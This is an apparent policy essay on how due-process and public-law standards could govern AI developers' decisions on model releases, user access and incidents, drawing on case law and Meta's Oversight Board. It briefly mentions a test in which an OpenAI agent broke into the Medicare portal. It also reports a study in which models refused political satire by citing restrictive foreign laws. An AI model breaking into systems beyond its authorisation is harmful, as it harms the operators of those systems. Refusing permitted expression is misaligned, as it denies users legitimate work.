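The limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 could fit either the first or the third row, because accounts differ on whether officials had a say in choosing OpenAI's partners. An applicant whom OpenAI turned away that month would have needed to see the correspondence to know whom to sue.

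Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's review of new models is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. Even if that is right, the court in *Brooks* wanted a link between the government and the specific act, so a general fear of officials would probably not make OpenAI a state actor. OpenAI says it limited the preview at the government's request, which is a much more specific link than Brooks had, though a request is weaker than an order.

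Officials did give an order in the case of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to set it aside, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. The law firm says there is no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds that covers every foreign person. The government has since lifted the controls, so a court might never decide whether they were lawful.

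A customer in that position has limited legal rights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government was probably relying on export control law, which lets officials impose a licence requirement by letter without first consulting the public. Congress has also exempted decisions under that law from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. A customer can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted beyond their powers, but not simply that the decision was arbitrary. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

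Due process applies to national security decisions. After the president ordered a company to give up wind farms near a naval site, a federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Anthropic, which said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, could have made a similar argument.

A court can also take part in the decision to suspend a user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended his account on April 8, and that on April 13 a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing on May 6. The Gold Report's *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech* adds that the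 man had no chance to be heard before the order, and that OpenAI argued that a court-ordered suspension was state action. The newsletter strongly opposes the order, but the legal distinction is sound, because the judge's order was an exercise of public power, while OpenAI's own suspension of the same account was a private act.

Even a claim against the government might fail if Nadia had never had access. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), due process protects a benefit only if the person already has a legitimate claim to it, not just a hope of receiving it. An approved user who was cut off by officials would have a better case than a new applicant. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) therefore advises Congress, if it creates a licensing scheme for models, to state clearly when an entitlement begins. Congress could do the same for access to restricted features, for example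 by stating that any researcher who meets published criteria is entitled to approval. Officials who refused Nadia would then have to tell her which criterion she had failed and let her respond.

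## Deciding which public-law standards should apply

Current law would probably do little to help Nadia, the researcher whom Curlew's developer refused access. Lawmakers could change that, and a developer could promise fairer treatment without waiting for them. Either could adopt only some public-law standards. For example, a company could owe people reasons but not a hearing, or appoint an independent decision-maker without allowing appeals.

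### The case for public-law standards

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) compare AI developers with social media companies. Yoshino and Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about users' posts. They think private companies in both industries exercise immense power over the public and that somebody has to constrain them. Services Australia, for example, had no vote at OpenAI and never agreed to the test in which an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal.

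When lawmakers can't say what the right decision about an AI model is, they can at least require a fair way of reaching it. The law doesn't require a chemical factory's manager to give a hearing to people who live nearby, although they also have no vote there. It sets safety limits and makes the owner pay for damage. AI differs because nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable, and the damage could exceed what a developer can pay. The case for requiring a fair process will weaken if regulators settle on firmer limits.

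The Oversight Board's open letter of October 1, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), bases a second argument on the warnings that AI companies have been giving policymakers and the public for years. High stakes justify some standards better than others, however. An officer who has no interest in the launch and must write down her reasons is likely to weigh the evidence more carefully, but inviting thousands of users to speak would not make a test for biological weapons more accurate.

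A third argument is that developers largely judge themselves. About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for independent oversight in October because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But it is doubtful whether the European rules cover unreleased models like those in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, and California's SB 53 requires developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves. Fair procedure would only partly solve this, because an impartial officer can still apply a weak threshold.

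OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote to the company's Safety and Security Committee that well-defined internal procedures are themselves a safety mechanism. They argue that if conduct that was normal last month can lead to dismissal, nobody knows what is allowed. They are parties to the dispute, so their letter cannot establish that OpenAI treated them unfairly. But their general point is sound, because the remaining staff can also learn from specific reasons for a dismissal what they may safely do.

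### The case against

In *Halleck*, the case about public-access television, Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that if owners who let others speak on their property had to obey constitutional limits, they might have to choose between accepting every speaker and accepting none. Similarly, if every refusal led to a long hearing, Curlew's developer might withdraw the hacking features from all outside researchers, including those who protect hospitals.

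This objection is weaker against a duty to give reasons, because the company can still refuse, but requiring reasons also compels speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated free-speech rights by making social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A law about access to AI should therefore require a company to give factual grounds, such as suspected hacking, but not its opinions on political speech.

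Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the organisation 80,000 Hours, is more worried about speed. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating. To halt a model's training under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its case again. Halting training for a year would mean winning nine times. If the government had a 90 per cent chance of winning each time and the results were independent, it would have only a 39 per cent chance of winning all nine (0.9⁹).

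Anthropic had some reason to want protection from hasty orders, because it lost the use of its newest models for 18 days in June. But public law does not always require a hearing before action is taken. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court let health inspectors seize and destroy food they thought was rotten without first hearing the owner, who could sue afterwards. A developer's responders can likewise act first in an incident.

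Elaborate procedure can also make a bad decision look respectable. In the podcast discussion *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kevin Frazier uses "governance theater" to describe institutions whose incentives don't match their purpose. Kenji Yoshino says that when he joined the Board, he was afraid of becoming a "heat shield" for Meta. He has seen no evidence that the Board protects the company from regulation, and points out that the EU passed its Digital Services Act anyway. This offers limited reassurance, since nobody knows what lawmakers would have done without the Board. The best protection is to let reviewers examine the evidence for a decision as well as whether the company completed each step.

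Finally, duties like a state's could bring state control. The Cato Institute feared that officials with power over releases would punish companies for their models' opinions. The Oversight Board gathered some relevant evidence by asking ten models for material such as protest leaflets and political satire about different governments. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, the models treated governments with restrictive speech laws differently and often cited those laws when refusing, even though the researchers were in Australia. Paolo Carozza, the Board's co-chair, called this "censorship by proxy".

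The study suggests that a developer can end up enforcing a state's wishes without any formal duty to do so, though it does not show that any government asked for those refusals. The models may have learned to refuse from their training data. The Board wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models. Requiring companies to give reasons in that form would limit state control, because the public could see what officials had asked for.

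### Individual and general decisions

Two tax disputes in Denver gave American administrative law a useful way of deciding who should get a hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving the street beside their land and let them object only in writing. The US Supreme Court held that they had a right to support their objections with argument and, if necessary, evidence, however informally.

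State officials later raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, and a landowner demanded a hearing. The US Supreme Court rejected the demand in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impractical to give everyone a direct voice. The paving case was different because it concerned a small number of people, "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

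A hearing is most useful when the person affected knows something that the decision-maker does not. Nadia can explain that she attacked a hospital's network because the hospital had hired her to test it. She has no such knowledge about whether the public should have Curlew. A company also could not hear everyone on that question, since giving one minute to each of the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function every month would take about 303 years.

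Refusing one person access therefore calls for specific reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal to someone who took no part in the refusal. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 applications a year, refuses 1,000 and hears 300 appeals. At two hours each, the appeals would take 600 hours, or about a third of one employee's working year. The company could tell Nadia which activity looked suspicious and on what date without revealing how its software detects attackers.

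Meta's Oversight Board recommended something similar in its first case about a disabled account. It upheld the ban but wanted users to have a page showing their violations and appeal options, and human reviewers to check borderline cases, according to Particle News.

Holmes's reasoning about general decisions fits companies less well. He thought the taxpayers could rely on "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule", because they could vote. The public has no vote on who runs OpenAI or Anthropic, so something else has to replace that power.

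The closest American model is the procedure for making federal regulations. An agency normally publishes a proposal, invites written comments and explains its final decision, but it can skip these steps in an emergency. A developer could publish a draft of its reasons before a general release, leaving out anything that would help an attacker, and answer the main comments in the final version. Two weeks would often be enough time for comments, and that period could overlap with a limited preview, which lasted 13 days for GPT-5.6.

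A company can ignore comments, which makes them weaker than votes. They should therefore go both to the officer who wants to approve the release and to a body that can halt it. At OpenAI, that body would be the Safety and Security Committee.

Some decisions fall between the two kinds. A rule against giving access to consultants who work alone is general in form, but if Nadia is the only such applicant, it decides her case, so she should be able to contest it. An incident can also affect one organisation in an exceptional way. Before publishing an account that names a victim, a developer should give the victim a day or two to correct mistakes in it.

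### Attaching the standards by contract or regulation

Jody Freeman, an administrative law scholar at Harvard, has proposed a way to apply public-law standards to companies that the Constitution does not reach. She starts from the view in Freeman (2000) that no realm is purely public or private, because the two sides constantly negotiate with each other. In a 2003 *Harvard Law Review* article, she argued that governments could use privatisation to extend public-law norms to the private bodies they hire or regulate. Freeman (2006), in *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization*, calls this "publicization", in which private companies accept public goals in exchange for lucrative opportunities to deliver goods and services.

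A government department that wanted to buy Curlew could require its developer to give every refused applicant reasons and an impartial appeal. The developer could turn down the contract, so this would interfere less with owners' rights than a constitutional duty would. Freeman (2001), in *The Contracting State*, expected growing pressure to include norms of fairness, rationality and accountability in government contracts.

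Jon Michaels, a law professor at UCLA, is much more hostile to privatisation. His book *Constitutional Coup* (2017) argues that handing government work to contractors removes the checks that civil servants and the public place on political leaders. A reviewer for the Federalist Society disputes some of his premises and his remedies. Michaels's argument applies only partly to AI, since civil servants never made release decisions. It is more relevant to arrangements like the GPT-5.6 preview, in which officials influenced a company without formally deciding anything. A contract could make such influence routine and hide it in terms outsiders never see.

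Freeman recognises some of this danger in *The Contracting State*, where she warns that widespread contracting could weaken both the legislature and the executive. Any contract that holds a developer to public-law standards should therefore be public and let a refused applicant enforce it. Otherwise only the department could complain, and it might have no interest in doing so.

Contracts also bind only companies that want the government's business, while regulation can cover the rest. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies online platforms, said on a Lawfare podcast in August that the White House might be about to set up an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. FINRA is a private body that supervises American stockbrokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Federal law requires FINRA to notify anyone it wants to bar, give them a chance to be heard and state its grounds.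 They can then appeal to the commission. Congress could put the same duties on an AI body, including when it restricts access to a model.

In November 2026, for example, the European Commission accepted commitments from Meta to let users explain why they are appealing against a moderation decision and attach up to three files, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*. The commitments are legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to Mediafax's *Meta va simplifica raportarea conținutului ilegal pe Facebook și Instagram*. A text box is a modest kind of hearing, but it can serve millions of people. The Commission needed more than a year after its preliminary findings to obtain these commitments.

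### Meta's Oversight Board as a trial

Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, is the longest-running test of whether a company can create an independent body to judge its decisions. Yoshino says it came "out of utter crisis". Meta, then called Facebook, was facing the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and accusations that it had contributed to the massacre of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

Facebook chose the first few members of its Oversight Board, who helped select others. After that, the Board was to lead selection and a trust would formally appoint members, according to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). Facebook also chose the trust's individual trustees, as Lawfare notes. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case, under a charter rule quoted in Facebook's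 *Capturing Feedback* (2019). Meta excludes its current and former employees, and the spouses of current ones. These protections are clearer than any that Anthropic has published for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

The Oversight Board's funding is less secure. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists Meta's commitments of $130 million in 2020, $150 million in 2022 and at least $30 million a year for three years from 2024. Meta cannot take back money it has put into the Board's irrevocable trust, but it can decline to add more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026 and told members that it might stop after 2028. In May the Board announced more money to keep it running through 2028. Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reported that Meta had not yet transferred all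 of the 2028 funds.

A body that needs its next payment from the company it judges has a reason to hold back criticism. The Board still criticised Meta in April 2025 for "hastily" dismantling its American fact-checking operation, according to CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*. The cuts came the following year, but Platformer attributes them to budget pressures and changing priorities, so they are not good evidence of retaliation.

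The Board can bind Meta only on whether to remove or restore particular content. In 2023 it ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents. Meta obeyed, although Yoshino had feared that Hun Sen might block Facebook in response. But Meta rejected the Board's nonbinding recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts.

By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos report that, by the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80 per cent of 326 recommendations, but that includes some whose feasibility Meta has only promised to explore. In both counts, a small change of wording weighs as much as a major change of policy.

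Some of the Oversight Board's recommendations have had measurable effects. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, credits the Board with making Meta's notices more specific when Meta removes content after a government report. According to Meta's figures, the rate at which it notified users rose over a year by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram. These figures concern one of the standards at issue here, whether people learn why a company acted against them.

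Meta's Oversight Board hears only a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives and can take months to decide a case, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. It has averaged about 35 decisions a year on a budget of $30 million, or roughly $850,000 a decision, though the money also pays for policy work. Klonick calls criticism of the small caseload misguided, because many cases involve plain mistakes that Meta is happy to correct, and the Board's recommendations matter more. Yoshino agrees that the recommendations have had the greater impact. This is a good defence of the Board as a source of better rules, but it doesn't help users whose appeals are never picked. An AI developer would therefore need a cheap first level of appeal and could save an expensive board for the hardest cases.

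The strongest criticism followed Meta's policy changes of January 2025. Michael McConnell, a member of the Board, said that one of the changes "came as a surprise to us", according to Fortune (2025). Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 advocates and other groups asked the Board's members to resign. Ben Wyskida, a spokesperson for a rival group of critics, said that "the experiment has failed" in Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025).

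That verdict is too harsh for individual cases, where the Board can make Meta restore a post and, by Yoshino's account, Meta has followed its orders. It is fairer on policy, because Meta can rewrite the rules for billions of users without asking the Board. An AI board with the same powers could reinstate Nadia but could not stop the company from changing the threshold for releasing Curlew.

### What AI companies could copy

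Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company could remove them only for cause. Funding would be irrevocable. The company would have to respond publicly to every decision, including advisory ones. Yoshino and Lemos call Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret.

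They also want the body to apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. Meta's Board uses international human rights law as well as Meta's rules. Human rights law would suit many access decisions, since it covers discrimination and limits on expression, but it doesn't set the score on a biology test that makes a model too dangerous to release. Frazier also questions whether any single body would have the expertise, time and resources to judge decisions about AI. To judge releases, the members would therefore need technical staff and a standard that somebody else had written.

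Such a body is also hard to fund. Yoshino says that other companies told the Board they valued its opinions but saw no reason to join, because they could read the opinions for free. If the Board were starting now, he would want the whole industry to fund it. He would still prefer several bodies to one, so that none became too powerful. But he expects companies to act only after a crisis, and as of July 2026 none besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

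### Review after the event

Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed, usually with limited harm. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, and even for a model it can switch off, a slow review may come too late. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a three-month review of the first would have ended after the second was in use. The Oversight Board has an expedited procedure for urgent cases, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, but that too begins after Meta has acted.

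Yoshino and Lemos say that AI needs accountability "before, not after, a catastrophe occurs". Creating a board before a catastrophe is not enough if the board reviews models only after their release. The Board's policy advisory opinions are a better example to follow. Meta asked for one on expanding Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, and Turner expects it to guide the international roll-out. Meta does not have to follow such advice. An AI developer could similarly ask for advice before a release, but let the reviewers hold the release until they answer, with a deadline to prevent indefinite delay.

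Whether a review before release is worthwhile depends on how easily the company can undo the release. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, and a two-week review would catch half of such flaws. If the company publishes the weights, the flaw would cause $1 billion in damage. If it keeps the model on its own computers, it could limit the damage to $50 million by switching the model off. The review would prevent $5 million of expected damage if the weights were published (0.5 × 0.01 × $1 billion) and $250,000 if the company hosted the model. If a two-week delay cost $2 million, the company should review the model before publishing its weights. It could release a hosted model to a limited group and review it while they used it.

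A late review can still improve the next decision, as many of the Board's recommendations have done.

### Matching the standards to the decisions

The table suggests which standards to apply and estimates the time each would take. It assumes that the developer has already appointed deputies and people to hear appeals.

| Standard | Release decisions | Access decisions | Incident decisions | Cost in time |
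|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A published draft, then a final version that answers the main comments | A short, specific explanation to the applicant | A brief note at the time and a published account later | Two weeks per release, less if a preview overlaps; 15 minutes per refusal; a few minutes during an incident |
| Recusal | A deputy replaces an officer with a personal interest | A colleague takes over the application | For disclosure and restart, but never for an urgent shutdown | Less than a day |
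| Independent appointment | For the officer who can refuse a release | For whoever hears appeals | For those who decide on disclosure and restart | A few months per appointment, and none per decision |
| Hearing | None, unless the decision singles out a person or company | A written reply before refusal, or soon after an urgent suspension | None before a shutdown; the victim may correct the draft account | None for most releases; up to a week per refusal; one or two days before publication |
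| Appeal | To a committee that can halt the release, before launch if the company is publishing weights | To someone who took no part in the refusal | Against a restart, but not against a shutdown | Up to two weeks per release; ten working days per refusal; one or two days per restart |
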